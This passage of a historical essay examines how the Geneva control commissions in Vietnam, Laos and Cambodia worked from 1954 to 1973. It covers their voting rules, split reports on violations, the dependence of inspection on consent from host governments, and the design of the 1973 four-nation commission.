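Article 27 offers an answer, because it made the signatories "and their successors in their functions" responsible for observing the terms. South Vietnam took over the zone that the agreement had assigned to French forces, and keeping that territory while rejecting the restrictions that came with it seems hard to justify. South Vietnam's position was stronger on the elections, because the ceasefire mentioned them only in passing. The promise to hold them in July 1956, under a commission drawn from India, Canada and Poland, was in the conference's Final Declaration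 (reproduced in Vancouver Island University's *The Geneva Conference, 1954*). The United States qualified that declaration with one of its own, according to the CIA's *Indochina Report* (1954).

The elections never took place. The Government of Canada writes that South Vietnam postponed them with the tacit approval of the West, and that Western governments, including Canada's, expected the communists to win. Canada, one of the three states due to supervise the vote, was therefore content for it not to happen. The ICSC stayed on, and in April 1958 it moved its headquarters from Hanoi to Saigon, where the government did not accept the agreement the commission was enforcing.

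### Eleven interim reports

The ICSC published eleven interim reports on Vietnam, whose dates are listed in Edwin Moise's bibliography at Clemson University. The first covered four months, from August to December 1954, and the next two covered two months each. The periods then grew longer, reaching nearly eight months for the sixth report, a year for the tenth and thirteen months for the eleventh, which ran to the end of February 1961. Reports this far apart were of little use in stopping any violations they recorded.

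The early reports contained disputes that the ICSC had not settled. Papers Past's *Truce Breaches in Vietnam*, a news story about the third report, appeared in June 1955, more than two months after the period the report covered. Charges and counter-charges of breaches were still under investigation. The fourth report, for April to August 1955, included a minority judgement by Canada. Poland later dissented from the special report of June 1962, which the U.S. State Department published with protests about poor cooperation from both zones.

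### When an unwilling government gave way

The Government of Canada argues that the ICSC had no real power where the parties disagreed. The separation of the armies and the failure over arms both fit this explanation, but the movement of civilians fits less well. Northern officials did not want to lose hundreds of thousands of people, yet they moved 8,268 of them out of Phat Diem after a team intervened. Słowiak believes the mere presence of inspectors was often enough to make local officials let people go.

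The ICSC's part in the whole migration was probably much smaller. French and American ships carried most of the refugees, French forces held Haiphong until the final stage of the withdrawal, and many people left without help from inspectors. At Ba Lang, the authorities were determined to stop a revolt and kept the team away.

In its first years the ICSC could sometimes get an unwilling government to act because that government wanted something else more. According to Słowiak, both Vietnamese governments wanted to avoid publicity about violations. The North also wanted the French to leave on time and the elections to take place, so it had good reason to be seen keeping the agreement. By the summer of 1956 the French had gone and South Vietnam had refused to hold the vote, so the North had much less to gain from a favourable report. It then began sending agents into the South to build support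 and stir up revolution.

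## The commissions in Laos and Cambodia after 1954

The Geneva Conference created separate commissions for Laos and Cambodia, each with an Indian chairman and the same three member countries as the commission in Vietnam. In Cambodia the parties had carried out most of the military terms by the end of 1954. But in Laos a communist-led force kept two provinces until 1957, and fighting had resumed by 1959.

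The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Laos* (The World and Japan Database, 1954) and the *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Cambodia* (The World and Japan Database, 1954) had almost identically worded voting rules. Both let a majority adopt most recommendations but, as in Vietnam, required unanimity on violations that might restart the war. The agreements differed mainly in their provisions for the local rebels.

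### Demobilisation and an election in Cambodia

The Cambodian delegates held out longer than anyone else at Geneva. Eden's memoirs, quoted in *Canada’s Role in the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Cambodia* (1970), describe a gruelling session that ended after two in the morning on 21 July with "some surprising last-minute concessions by Molotov". The Cambodians won the right to seek foreign military aid for their defence, over North Vietnam's objections, and did not have to give the rebels any territory. The Khmer Resistance Forces, allies of the Viet Minh, had thirty days to demobilise where they were, and foreign troops had ninety days to leave. In return, the government promised the former rebels equal rights, including the vote, and no reprisals.

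According to UQAM's *Geneva Accords Cambodia 1954*, about 2,400 North Vietnamese troops and 1,000 Cambodian rebels left for northern Vietnam between 12 and 18 October, with the commission's help. According to an American embassy telegram published by the U.S. State Department, however, Cambodian officials had complained to the embassy in September that only some of the rebels had demobilised and that they should have surrendered their arms. The agreement did not mention surrendering arms, so the commission had little to enforce. But the remaining rebels had no zone of their own in which to reorganise.

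The conference's Final Declaration noted Cambodia's promise to hold elections in 1955. Country Studies' *Domestic Developments* states that the Geneva agreement required the commission to monitor them. Phnom Penh Post's *1955 polls* finds no such role in the Final Declaration and reports that supporters of King Norodom Sihanouk questioned the commission's mandate. The newspaper is probably right, since the ceasefire agreement's list of the commission's tasks covers withdrawals, prisoners and arms but not elections.

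Sihanouk abdicated in March 1955 to enter politics, and his new movement won every seat in the elections that followed. The commission said afterwards that it had only observed the elections and had no right to draw conclusions about them as a whole. Even so, it considered the political settlement complete and, on the basis of those elections, closed the question of the rebels' return to civilian life.

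The commission also had few limits on arms to enforce. In Cambodia it supervised only the government's declaration that it would not ask for foreign arms or instructors "except for the purpose of the effective defence of the territory". When Cambodia signed a military aid agreement with the United States in May 1955, the Indian chairman raised it with the foreign minister. But a breach was hard to prove, because almost any weapon can be used for defence.

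### The Cambodian border

With the ceasefire terms largely fulfilled, Canada proposed winding up the commission. In a draft resolution included in the commission's report for October 1955 to December 1956, Canada argued that Cambodia was now sovereign, stable and a member of the United Nations. The commission stayed, though according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Cambodia (1954-present)* it had shrunk from about 500 people at the start to about 96.

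In 1957 the Cambodian government also used the commission to raise detailed complaints about border violations by South Vietnam and a military build-up on the South Vietnamese side. The members could not agree on how to handle the complaints. They held an extraordinary meeting on 9 May and eventually issued majority and minority reports. They divided again in a special report of 15 June 1964, which had a minority report attached.

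The agreement was poorly suited to such cases. It let mobile teams move freely in the regions along Cambodia's frontiers, but gave them no right to follow raiders into South Vietnam, where a different commission was responsible. Sihanouk's government nevertheless valued the inspectors. Its representative praised their "efficiency" in the UN Security Council in May 1964, a month before the divided report. In 1967 Canada's foreign minister, Paul Martin, was still trying to get the commission to consider the border question.

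Sihanouk's government asked the commission to leave Cambodia in 1969, probably partly because, after more than a decade of divided reports, it offered him little protection from either side in the Vietnam War. The commission adjourned at the end of that year. In May 1970, two months after Sihanouk's overthrow, an international conference called for the commission to be reactivated, and the United States supported the call.

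### Two provinces in Laos

The Pathet Lao, the Viet Minh's allies in Laos, did much better at Geneva than the Cambodian rebels. UQAM's *Geneva Accords Laos 1954* attributes this to pressure from the Vietnamese and Chinese delegations. Article 14 sent the Pathet Lao's fighting units to Phongsaly and Sam Neua, two northern provinces bordering Vietnam, "pending a political settlement". The article did not specify who would govern the provinces in the meantime or set a deadline for the settlement.

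Most French and North Vietnamese troops left Laos by mid-November 1954, although the commission complained that poor cooperation from both sides made the withdrawal hard to supervise. The royal government then claimed the right to restore its administration in the two provinces. The Pathet Lao replied that the government had had no forces there since 1953.

*Canada's Role in the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Laos* (Dai, 1973) follows the dispute through the commission's reports. The commission had its military committee investigate. On 7 April 1955 the Canadian member proposed a finding that royal forces had operated in parts of the two provinces up to the ceasefire, and that the Pathet Lao must respect the territory those forces had held. The Indian chairman sympathised with the proposal, but the Polish member opposed it.

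On 20 April a majority adopted a weaker request that both sides stop increasing their forces in the provinces. The Polish member declared even this invalid, arguing that it amended Article 14 and that amendments had to be unanimous. The argument was weak, since Article 14 says nothing about a right to reinforce. But it shows how a member without the votes to defeat a motion could still contest which voting rule applied to it.

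That same month, the leaders of India, China, North Vietnam and Laos met at the Bandung conference of Asian and African states. Their meeting led to a joint statement that treated the settlement as an internal question for the royal government and the Pathet Lao to resolve. India thus publicly left to the parties a question that the Indian chairman was trying to settle in the commission.

The parties reached an agreement in November 1957. Prince Souvanna Phouma, the prime minister, brought his half-brother Souphanouvong, the leader of the Pathet Lao, into a coalition cabinet. The government recovered the two provinces, and the commission's military committee reported that about 1,500 Pathet Lao soldiers had joined the national army and another 4,284 had been discharged. A commission resolution may have encouraged the talks, but the settlement followed direct bargaining between the princes.

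### The adjournment of 1958

J. F. Engers, a United Nations official, analysed the coalition's collapse in an internal memorandum for the Secretary-General (Engers (1960), in *Note on the Situation in Laos*). In partial elections in May 1958, the Pathet Lao's new party and its allies won 40 per cent of the vote and about 60 per cent of the contested seats. The result alarmed conservative politicians, the army and the United States, which funded and equipped the army.

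Souvanna Phouma's government meanwhile asked the commission to wind up, saying that the elections and reunification had completed the commission's work. Canada agreed, Poland objected, and India hesitated before siding with Canada. On 19 July the commission voted by majority to adjourn indefinitely, adding that it "may be reconvened in accordance with normal procedures".

Article 39 allowed the commission to reduce its activities gradually, but only by a unanimous decision and after consulting the commissions in Vietnam and Cambodia. It would be odd if closing one inspection post took three votes but stopping all inspection took only two. In January 1959 Britain and the Soviet Union, as Co-Chairmen of the Geneva Conference, addressed this in messages printed in Hansard. They called the vote a "procedural decision" unrelated to dissolving the commission and said that it did not affect Article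 39. This reading suited both governments, because Britain did not have to send the inspectors back to Laos and the Soviet Union kept a commission that still existed in law and could be recalled.

The adjournment left the Pathet Lao without the Polish member, whom Engers called a "friend at the court". The reconciliation on which Souvanna Phouma had based his request ended within a month of the vote. In August a new cabinet under Phoui Sananikone excluded the Pathet Lao.

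### The crisis of 1959

The commission's return now became a political issue. Phoui's government could not invite the inspectors back without admitting that the settlement was incomplete. In Engers's account, North Vietnam wanted them back and created border incidents from December 1958 partly for that reason. Its troops occupied some districts east of Tchépone, where the commission had once had a fixed team, and Hanoi then proposed that the commission decide who owned the districts. A minister told Parliament in June 1959 that India also wanted the commission to reconvene, but that Britain and Canada opposed it (Hansard).

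Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, tried a compromise in which the commission would meet briefly to endorse a UN mediator. Phoui seemed willing to consider a limited revival of the commission, but he backed down when an anti-communist group in his cabinet threatened to remove him. The Laotian government even refused a visa to the commission's last Indian chairman, who planned a personal visit to Vientiane connected with the mediation.

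In July and August a rebellion spread through the northern provinces with North Vietnamese help. On 4 September Laos asked the United Nations for military assistance, and three days later the Security Council decided to send a subcommittee to gather facts. An American paper in the National Library of Sweden shows that the United States planned to get around a Soviet veto by having the Council's president rule that the resolution was procedural and therefore not subject to veto. Canada and India had used the same kind of distinction to outvote Poland in 1958.

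The subcommittee reported in November that North Vietnam had supplied the rebels with arms, equipment and political cadres. It said the information did not clearly establish that regular North Vietnamese troops had crossed the frontier. Engers thought the subcommittee's membership was one-sided but its report fairly objective. The subcommittee's inspectors had no Polish colleague to obstruct them, yet they could not confirm the government's main charge. The government was partly to blame, because it had not mentioned the occupied districts near Tchépone in its appeal, so the subcommittee treated them as outside its terms of reference.

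### Return in 1961

By early 1961 Laos was in a civil war, with the Soviet Union and North Vietnam supporting one side and the United States the other. Sihanouk proposed a new international conference. Britain and the United States wanted a ceasefire first, with the commission to confirm it, so the inspectors returned that spring. Time's *Laos* put their number at 90. (The Government of Canada dates the second mission from May 1962, but American and British records show that it was at work a year earlier.)

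The fourteen-state conference opened in Geneva in May. Within weeks the Pathet Lao and North Vietnamese attacked Padong, a government outpost held by Hmong soldiers. In *Telegram From the Delegation to the Conference on Laos*, Harriman reported pressing his Soviet counterpart, Georgi Pushkin, for an immediate investigation by the commission, though the Hmong had already abandoned the post. The attack gave the delegates a practical reason to argue about who could send inspectors and how quickly.

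In August the American, British and French foreign ministers agreed that the commission should be able to investigate anywhere in Laos at the request of the government, the commission or any one member (Rusk, in *Telegram From Secretary of State Rusk to the Department of State*). They also wanted no member to have a veto, majority and minority reports, and inspectors with their own transport and radios. These terms would have let Canada start an investigation alone and publish its own findings if Poland disagreed.

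The Soviet Union wanted unanimity. Its allies had soldiers in Laos and depended on routes through it, and under majority rule two of the commission's three members could expose them. Zhou Enlai had objected more generally at Geneva in 1954 that majority rule was a device for imposing the will of most states on the rest. Souvanna Phouma, whom most delegations expected to lead the next government, held that any investigation needed the Laotian government's consent, but said privately that it would never refuse.

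By late September Pushkin had moved a little on both points. According to Harriman, he still rejected majority voting but hinted at exceptions to strict unanimity. He also agreed that the commission should investigate "in agreement with" the government instead of "with agreement by" it. He explained that a general understanding with the government would be enough, so the commission would not have to ask permission each time. In the same conversation he admitted that the North Vietnamese troops intended to disappear before anyone could investigate them, and said he assumed the Thais and South Vietnamese would do the same.

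### The rules of 1962

The conference participants signed the Declaration on the Neutrality of Laos and its protocol on 23 July 1962. The protocol separated the decision to investigate from the decision on what the investigators had found.

| Step | What the protocol required |
|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | A request by the government, or a majority vote of the commission with the government's concurrence |
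| Sending a team | The government's concurrence |
| Carrying out the investigation | A majority vote on disputed questions |
| Reporting the facts | An agreed report, in which members could express their differences |
| Adopting conclusions or recommendations | Unanimity |
| Deciding on violations involving foreign troops, arms or the ceasefire | Unanimity |
| Other questions, including procedure | A majority vote |

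India and Canada could therefore open an investigation over Poland's objection, but they could not adopt a conclusion without Poland. Time's *Laos the Three Princes*, written while the conference was still sitting, described the emerging terms as giving the commission more authority to investigate. This was true of opening investigations, but the commission lost authority over findings. Under the 1954 agreement, a majority could have ruled on an illegal arms shipment, while the new protocol required unanimity on arms as well.

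The three Western governments had also lost the provision for separate minority reports. A dissenting member could now record its view only inside a report that all three commission members had agreed. The protocol did not specify what the others should do if one member refused to agree to any text. Harriman and Arthur Lall, who led the Indian delegation, exchanged letters about the meaning of "agreed reports" in December 1961. According to an editorial note by the U.S. State Department, the American delegation also kept memoranda on the voting article and on the history of the word "concurrence". The Western delegations evidently expected to argue about these terms again.

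They did better on transport. The government would normally supply vehicles and radios for payment, but the Co-Chairmen agreed that the commission would have "full control" of the equipment while using it. The protocol gave the commission no authority over demobilisation. In July 1962 Pushkin had told the Americans that demobilisation was as much an internal Laotian matter as elections, which nobody proposed to supervise (U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Conference on Laos*).

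### Investigations after 1962

Foreign troops were supposed to leave that autumn through checkpoints, where the commission's inspectors could count only the soldiers who came. William Sullivan, a State Department official, told a Senate subcommittee in 1969 that by September 1962 it was clear Hanoi had left some 6,000 soldiers behind. He was testifying during a war with North Vietnam, but his account agrees with what Pushkin had said in 1961.

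The commission later investigated an attack on Dong Hene, in the southern province of Savannakhet. Dai cites the commission's report, whose title attributes the attack to North Vietnamese troops. This was probably the report, signed only by the Indian and Canadian representatives, that a British MP asked about in July 1966 (Hansard). If so, India and Canada issued a conclusion on foreign troops without Poland, although the protocol required all three to agree.

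The minister replied that she would read the report when it reached London and consult the Soviet Co-Chairman "in the normal way" about what to do with it. India and Canada had put an accusation on record by signing, but North Vietnam kept its troops in Laos. The United States was also fighting there, mainly from the air. In February 1971 a Canadian member of parliament asked whether the country should stay on a control commission "which controls nothing". Canada stayed until the commission closed in June 1974.

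### Why Cambodia went better

Laos was harder to inspect than Cambodia. The US Pacific Command's history of 1961, released as CINCPAC (2024), describes a long border, jungle-covered mountains and a lack of communications of every kind. These conditions helped troops move unseen. But the commission had fixed teams in both Pathet Lao provinces under the 1954 agreement, and the dispute there was about who had the right to govern the provinces, which better roads would not have settled.

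Whether the rebels kept territory mattered more. The Cambodian resistance had to disband or leave, and its Vietnamese allies went home. The Pathet Lao kept an army in two provinces beside North Vietnam, where it could wait for acceptable terms. Under the agreements, mobile teams also needed permission to travel outside the frontier regions. In Cambodia only the royal army's command had to give it, but in Laos it had to come from whichever side held the area. After 1962, the Laotian government's concurrence was of limited use because the Pathet Lao controlled most of the country outside the Mekong valley.

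Cambodia's later history supports this explanation. The rules, the members, the terrain and the government were the same in 1964 as in 1954, and the government still wanted inspection. But soldiers from the war in Vietnam were now crossing the border. The commission, which had earlier helped 3,400 fighters leave in one week, could not agree on a report about the border.

Voting rules had a smaller effect. A Canadian and Indian majority was enough to suspend the Laos commission in 1958 and probably to accuse North Vietnam in 1966, but in 1955 it could not return the royal government to its northern provinces. Host consent best explains when the inspectors left. Both commissions stopped work after their host governments asked them to leave. In Laos, Poland's vote, India's second thoughts and North Vietnam's demands did not bring the inspectors back while Phoui refused to have them.

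## Split reports and decline in Vietnam, 1962–1973

On 2 June 1962 the ICSC sent the Co-Chairmen of the Geneva Conference a Special Report on the new war in South Vietnam. The commission found that the South had illegally accepted American troops and weapons, and that the North was sending men and arms to the guerrillas fighting the southern government. All three members agreed on the finding against the South, but Poland dissented from the finding against the North.

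The South's breach was easy to see. In December 1961 President Diem's government told the ICSC that it would ask the United States for help, because the commission could not stop subversion from the North. According to Roman Jasica, a Polish lawyer who had spent nearly four years with his country's delegation, the transport *Core* then reached Saigon with 36 helicopters, two aeroplanes and 378 American officers and men (*Den internasjonale kontrollkommisjonen i Vietnam*, 1966). Early in 1962 the United States set up a military command in South Vietnam. The ICSC concluded that the two countries now had a de facto military alliance, which the ceasefire agreement prohibited.

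It was less certain that India would also vote against the North. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), US Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested to an ambassador in February 1962 that the Indian chairman might prefer to ignore violations by both sides. The ambassador rejected this, but said that American aid was so visible that it was causing the Indians some difficulty. Three months later India voted for both findings.

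### The case against the North

South Vietnam and its supporters sent the ICSC about 200 complaints of northern subversion between 1960 and 1962. The delegations disagreed about whether to investigate, so they referred the complaints to the ICSC's legal committee, where advisers from all three countries sat under an Indian chairman.

The Polish delegation considered the fighting in the South a civil war not covered by the Geneva agreements. Jasica adds that most of the complaints described what guerrillas had done and contained no evidence of northern responsibility. He also thought any investigation in the South would have to take place without the accused party, which could not then prove its innocence. India and Canada outvoted Poland in the committee, and the ICSC adopted the majority's conclusions.

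The British government summarised these conclusions in a note to Moscow, printed in Hansard (1962). According to the note, there was enough evidence to show "beyond reasonable doubt" that the North Vietnamese army had violated four articles of the ceasefire in specific instances. It had sent armed and unarmed men, weapons and supplies into the South to support and carry out attacks. The North had also let its territory be used to encourage the overthrow of the southern government. Poland attached a dissent, and India attached a refutation of it the same day.

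The argument about civil war was weak because the ceasefire prohibited the North from sending soldiers and weapons across the demarcation line, whatever had caused the fighting in the South. Diem's repression of former Viet Minh supporters may well have started the rebellion, as Jasica maintained, and by his count the ICSC had recorded 49 southern breaches of the ban on reprisals by January 1959.

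Poland had a better argument about the evidence. Jasica writes that the finding rested entirely on the majority report of the legal committee, which had examined material from Saigon. In his account, the committee decided only that the complaints might contain clear evidence and that the ICSC should investigate them, which is much weaker than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The wartime journalist Wilfred Burchett, who sympathised with Hanoi, charged in *The Furtive War* that Washington had published its own "Blue Book" on northern aggression in December 1961 to press the ICSC into adopting a report based on it. He may have been right about the American motive, but this would not show that India and Canada copied their findings from the book.

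The majority could have answered these criticisms by publishing its evidence, and Jasica says it promised a detailed report. The Canadians and Indians completed a legal report on northern subversion in 1963, but India refused to release it over the next two years, Brendan Kelly writes in his introduction to the Canadian diplomats' recollections in *Supervising a Peace that Never Was* (Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert 2023). In 1966 Jasica was still complaining that nobody had seen the evidence.

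Kelly partly attributes India's caution to its war with China, which broke out a few months after the Special Report. India then wanted to exploit the split between China and the Soviet Union, North Vietnam's other main backer, so it avoided offending Moscow. India's relations with Hanoi had already broken down by 1962. Historians usually also attribute that breakdown to India's growing tension with China, but Gadkar-Wilcox, in *Laos, North Vietnam, and the Credibility of Nehru's Leadership in Asia, 1954-1962*, uses Indian archives to question that explanation and draws attention to Laos.

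### What the Co-Chairmen did with the report

Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on when to publish the report. The British proposed releasing it in London and Moscow on 21 June. After the Soviet government did not reply and incomplete accounts appeared in the press, Britain published it alone on 25 June.

In its note of 14 June, Britain had asked the Soviet Union to join it in telling the ICSC to concentrate on preventing further northern violations. It also wanted the commission to deal quickly with southern complaints and consider stationing mobile teams on Vietnam's borders. Britain acknowledged in the note that American aid to the South had increased but did not mention the finding about an alliance. It argued that complaints of northern subversion went back to February 1959, whereas American assistance had intensified only in December 1961.

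This chronology made the American breaches look more recent than they were. Jasica cites the ICSC's ninth interim report, in which the commission counted 2,002 American military personnel arriving in the South by 1958 and only 1,243 leaving. It asked the South to send the other 759 away at once. The ICSC had thus objected to a smaller American build-up before the much larger one of 1961.

In its reply of 2 July, also printed in Hansard (1962), the Soviet Union pointed out that Britain had passed over the alliance. It supported "those parts of this report which were unanimously accepted" and otherwise endorsed Poland's dissent and Hanoi's position. It proposed a joint message telling the United States to stop importing arms, withdraw its personnel and close its military command. Each Co-Chairman wanted to send a message to the other's ally, and they sent neither. In July a member of parliament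 suggested recalling the Geneva Conference. Edward Heath refused on behalf of the British government, saying that the problem would be solved if the North ended its campaign.

The governments that had broken the ceasefire did not change course either. Hanoi continued to deny responsibility. Saigon and Washington said their military measures could end once the North stopped. Rusk's side had told the ambassador in February that the United States would work to restore the Geneva terms if the ICSC could halt infiltration. Kelly concludes that the report made no difference on the ground.

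### The air strikes of February 1965

When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in February 1965, India sided with Poland. On 13 February the two countries sent the Co-Chairmen a special message about the air strikes, and Canada added a minority statement.

Canada did not dispute the facts in the message but objected to what India and Poland had left out, its foreign minister, Paul Martin, told a parliamentary committee in June (quoted in Dai, 1966, *Canada's Role in the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam*). He argued that if Canada had simply signed, readers might have thought that the situation described in 1962 had changed and that the air strikes were the only violations since then. They might have blamed South Vietnam and the United States alone for the danger of a wider war. Canada therefore added material on northern subversion and South Vietnam's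 explanation of the strikes, without condoning the attacks.

Martin evidently cared about how the public would understand this. He personally helped shape the statement he used to present the message to parliament on 8 March, according to a 1973 study by the Canadian diplomat William Delworth, excerpted in University of Toronto Libraries' *Seaborn Final Mission and the End of Bacon*.

According to Martin, India and Poland had been unwilling to consider the additional facts. Jasica gave the Polish answer in lectures the following year, arguing that the rebellion was a response to Diem's terror, that nobody had produced proof of northern responsibility, and that American policy was the decisive cause of the war. On this view, Canada was adding an unproved accusation to an undisputed fact. India could not easily call the accusation unproved, since it had voted for it in 1962. Its best defence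 was probably that the strikes were new and dangerous, and that an urgent message about them did not need to review the whole war.

That would have been reasonable if the ICSC had been reporting regularly on both sides. But its eleventh and last interim report covered the period only up to February 1961, and India was withholding the legal report on the North, so Martin was right that a message about the strikes alone would mislead. His case would have been stronger if Canada had been able to publish the newer evidence with its statement.

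The British foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, told the Commons that he had proposed to the Soviet government that the Co-Chairmen circulate and then publish the documents (Hansard). Hugh Jenkins, the member who had asked about them, urged Britain to express an independent opinion on the war. The United States kept bombing, and in March it began a sustained campaign against the North and landed 3,500 marines in the South.

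### Whether the split reports were worth publishing

Poland's dissent cannot explain why the 1962 report failed to stop the violations, because the unanimous finding failed too. According to official figures given by Jasica, the number of American troops in the South rose from about 4,500 in early 1962 to 235,000 four years later. The ICSC had faced a similar problem in November 1956, when South Vietnam announced that it would no longer answer complaints about reprisals. All three members rejected this position, but the South kept to it.

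The reports were more useful to people outside the war. Readers of the full 1962 report could see that all three members, including US-friendly Canada, had found against the South, and that neutral India had also found against the North. They could also read why Poland disagreed with the finding against the North. In 1965, Canada's statement gave a fuller picture than India and Poland's message, and Canada's acceptance of the facts in that message made it harder to dismiss as communist propaganda.

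Publication also let a government use a finding against its enemy to excuse its own conduct. The publisher of Jasica's lectures noted that people often cited the 1962 report as a basis for American involvement in the war. But withholding the report would probably not have kept the Americans out, because they had published the Blue Book and begun their larger build-up six months before the ICSC reported.

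India's refusal to release the 1963 legal report is a better guide to what publishing nothing would have achieved. The refusal did not bring the members closer together or persuade the North to cooperate. It left the earlier finding without published support and made Poland's criticism harder to answer. Issuing the two split reports was therefore more useful than publishing nothing, although the 1962 report would have been considerably more useful with its evidence attached.

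### A commission with little left to inspect

The ICSC had begun to shrink before these disputes. In 1960, on the Co-Chairmen's proposal, it closed four of its fourteen fixed teams to save money, two in the North and two in the South.

The remaining inspectors found it increasingly hard to carry out inspections. Jasica writes that the ICSC had set the notice for an inspection at thirty minutes, but southern liaison officers demanded one or two days, supposedly to arrange security. According to a question in Hansard (1962), the commission complained in the Special Report that the South had persistently denied it the right to inspect since December 1961. The commission protested to both zones, which shows that the obstruction was not confined to the South.

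Jasica insists that inspectors always had more freedom in the North. But James Taylor, a Canadian diplomat who served in Hanoi in 1955 and 1956, told Lansdowne and colleagues in an interview that he could travel freely in the South but needed permission to leave Hanoi. He compared life at headquarters to being in prison. The accounts may differ partly because they describe different years, since the South became much more restrictive after Taylor left.

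Inspection in the North ended soon after the bombing began. North Vietnam asked the ICSC to withdraw its teams because it could no longer guarantee their safety. The Government of Canada dates this to March 1965, but *Peacekeeping and foreign policy* (Thakur, 1980) describes a second special report, dated 27 February, on the complete withdrawal of the teams. The danger was real, but the withdrawal also suited Hanoi because it removed foreign inspectors from the ports and border crossings through which military supplies could arrive.

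The three delegation heads still travelled to Hanoi, as they did together in April 1968. The journey could be dangerous. On 18 October 1965 an ICSC aircraft flying from Vientiane to Hanoi was lost over North Vietnam. Two Canadian soldiers, Sergeant J. S. Byrne and Corporal V. J. Perkin, were among the dead, and nobody recovered their bodies.

That year Blair Seaborn, the head of the Canadian delegation, urged his government to leave the ICSC. Kelly writes that the United States, both Vietnamese governments, Britain and the Soviet Union all wanted Canada to stay, because its departure would show how badly the Geneva settlement had broken down. The commission might also help with peace talks or supervise a later ceasefire. Canada also had its own reason to stay, since membership helped it resist any American request for troops. Taylor remarked that it was "almost impossible to kill an international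 organization". Canada kept its seat but reduced its military staff from a peak of 82 in July 1955 to about 20 by the start of 1970.

By 1972 India had angered the government of South Vietnam, where the ICSC had its headquarters. Thakur attributes this to India's having raised its relations with Hanoi to full ambassadorial level while keeping only a consulate in Saigon. The members also divided publicly again that year. India and Poland issued a joint statement, and Canada set out its own position on 3 October. The ICSC effectively ended on 29 January 1973, when a new commission took over under the Paris agreement.

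## The four-nation commission under the 1973 Paris agreement

Four parties signed the Paris agreement on 27 January 1973: the United States, South Vietnam, North Vietnam and the Provisional Revolutionary Government (PRG), which the communist-led guerrillas had set up in the South as a rival to the government in Saigon. *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (CVCE, 1973) provides for a ceasefire throughout South Vietnam from that night and gives the United States and its allies sixty days to withdraw. The International Commission of Control and Supervision (ICCS) was to supervise both. Its members were Canada and Poland, which had served on the old commission, and Hungary and Indonesia.

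Clemson University's bibliography classifies Hungary and Poland as communist members and Canada and Indonesia as anti-communist ones. The chair rotated, and nobody had a casting vote. The previous commission had an Indian chairman for nearly nineteen years, but the negotiators now returned to two members from each side, as in Korea.

The agreement gives no reason for leaving India out, but India's record was probably part of it. India had turned against one side in the split report of 1962 and against the other in 1965. By 1972 it had also fallen out with Saigon, which was unlikely to have welcomed another Indian chairman. Article 18 also made the choice of a neutral less important. It required the ICCS to work by "consultations and unanimity" and dropped the 1954 provisions for majority votes, so a neutral member could not have broken a tie.

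The membership seems to have been settled early. William Rogers, the US secretary of state, was discussing a commission of these four countries with Mitchell Sharp, Canada's foreign minister, in October 1972. Canada had no part in the secret negotiations.

### From complaint to report

Any of the four parties could lodge a complaint, which the ICCS then had to investigate. It could also investigate without a complaint if it had "other adequate grounds" to suspect a violation. Liaison officers from the parties concerned could accompany the investigating team as long as they did not delay it.

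The first obstacle was the make-up of the team. Article 9 of the ICCS protocol defined each team as "a single body" with representatives of all four members, whereas the NNSC in Korea had needed only one Swede and one Pole to conduct business. An ICCS member had to replace an absent officer immediately, but the protocol set no penalty for failing to do so.

All four members then had to agree on the report. If they could not, Article 3 required the ICCS to forward "the different views" to the parties, but provided that these "shall not be considered as reports of the Commission". A finding by three members therefore had no higher standing than the fourth member's objection. This was a step back from the old commission, where a majority report stood despite a dissent.

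The ICCS reported to the belligerents. Reports on matters such as the American withdrawal went to all four parties, but once the withdrawal was over, findings on the ceasefire and on arms imports went only to Saigon and the PRG. If the ICCS found a serious violation that it could not deal with, it was to tell the four parties so that they could consult. The agreement also set up joint military commissions of the parties. These referred disagreements they could not settle to the ICCS, whose members were countries friendly to the belligerents.

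An international conference met in Paris at the end of February and could have given the ICCS a wider audience, but its final act left the signatories to pass the commission's reports and views on to the other governments. On 5 March a British minister told Parliament that the Canadians "were not entirely happy" with the arrangements for reporting to the conference (Hansard (1973)).

### Sixty-two teams

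The ICCS was much larger than the inspectorate in Korea, which had twenty teams for the whole peninsula.

| Teams | Number |
|---|---|
| Regional headquarters | 7 |
| Saigon and its surroundings | 3 |
| Local areas | 26 |
| Listed border posts, ports and airfields | 12 |
| Further points of entry for replacement arms, and other tasks | 7 |
| Return of prisoners | 7 |

Each member had to supply 290 people: 27 at headquarters in Saigon, 147 on the teams and 116 in support. That made 1,160 in all.

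The commission's permanent bases were all in South Vietnam. Inspectors could enter the North to watch the release of prisoners, but they had no post there to observe soldiers or weapons leaving for the South. Inspectors had to detect these movements on arrival, at places such as Lao Bao and Ben Het near the Laotian border.

The agreement prohibited new troops from entering the South, but an inspector would have had trouble proving a breach. The text did not mention the North Vietnamese troops already there, and Article 13 left the question of "Vietnamese armed forces in South Vietnam" to Saigon and the PRG. Without a count of those troops on the day of the ceasefire, a team that met a North Vietnamese battalion could not easily tell whether it had arrived before or after that day. The NNSC had faced the same difficulty in Korea with the jets at Uiju.

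The rules on weapons followed the Korean ones in allowing piece-for-piece replacement. The Korean armistice had named the ports of entry, but in Vietnam, Saigon and the PRG had fifteen days to agree on them, and each side was to have the same number. Until they agreed, the teams had no lawful shipments to check.

The negotiators improved on Korea in one respect. The ICCS could buy its own vehicles and radios. The four parties each paid 23 per cent of its costs, and the four member nations each paid 2 per cent. A party that refused to approve a new budget could delay one-time purchases but could not stop the commission from spending at the old rate. The inspectors still relied for movement and safety on the armies around them, which had promised "full cooperation, assistance, and protection".

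The timetable was also slow. The regional teams had 48 hours to deploy, but most of the others had between 15 and 30 days. The rules therefore allowed the local and border posts to stand empty for half of the American withdrawal.

### Canada talks to the press

When Canada joined the three Geneva commissions in 1954, its government announced that "no useful purpose" would be served by continuing them if they failed (quoted in Lansdowne and colleagues), but Canada stayed in Vietnam until 1973. It was more careful about joining the new commission. According to the Government of Canada, it agreed to the American request in January 1973 on condition that it could withdraw. Its first commitment ran only to the end of March.

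The Canadian delegation, led by Michel Gauvin, also adopted an "open-mouth policy" of telling the world's press what it saw. This was a sensible response to the reporting rules, because a dissent submitted through the ICCS went to the belligerents, who could keep it from the public, while a journalist in Saigon would print it. Correspondents found the Canadians refreshingly frank at a time when the remaining American officers had orders not to talk to the press.

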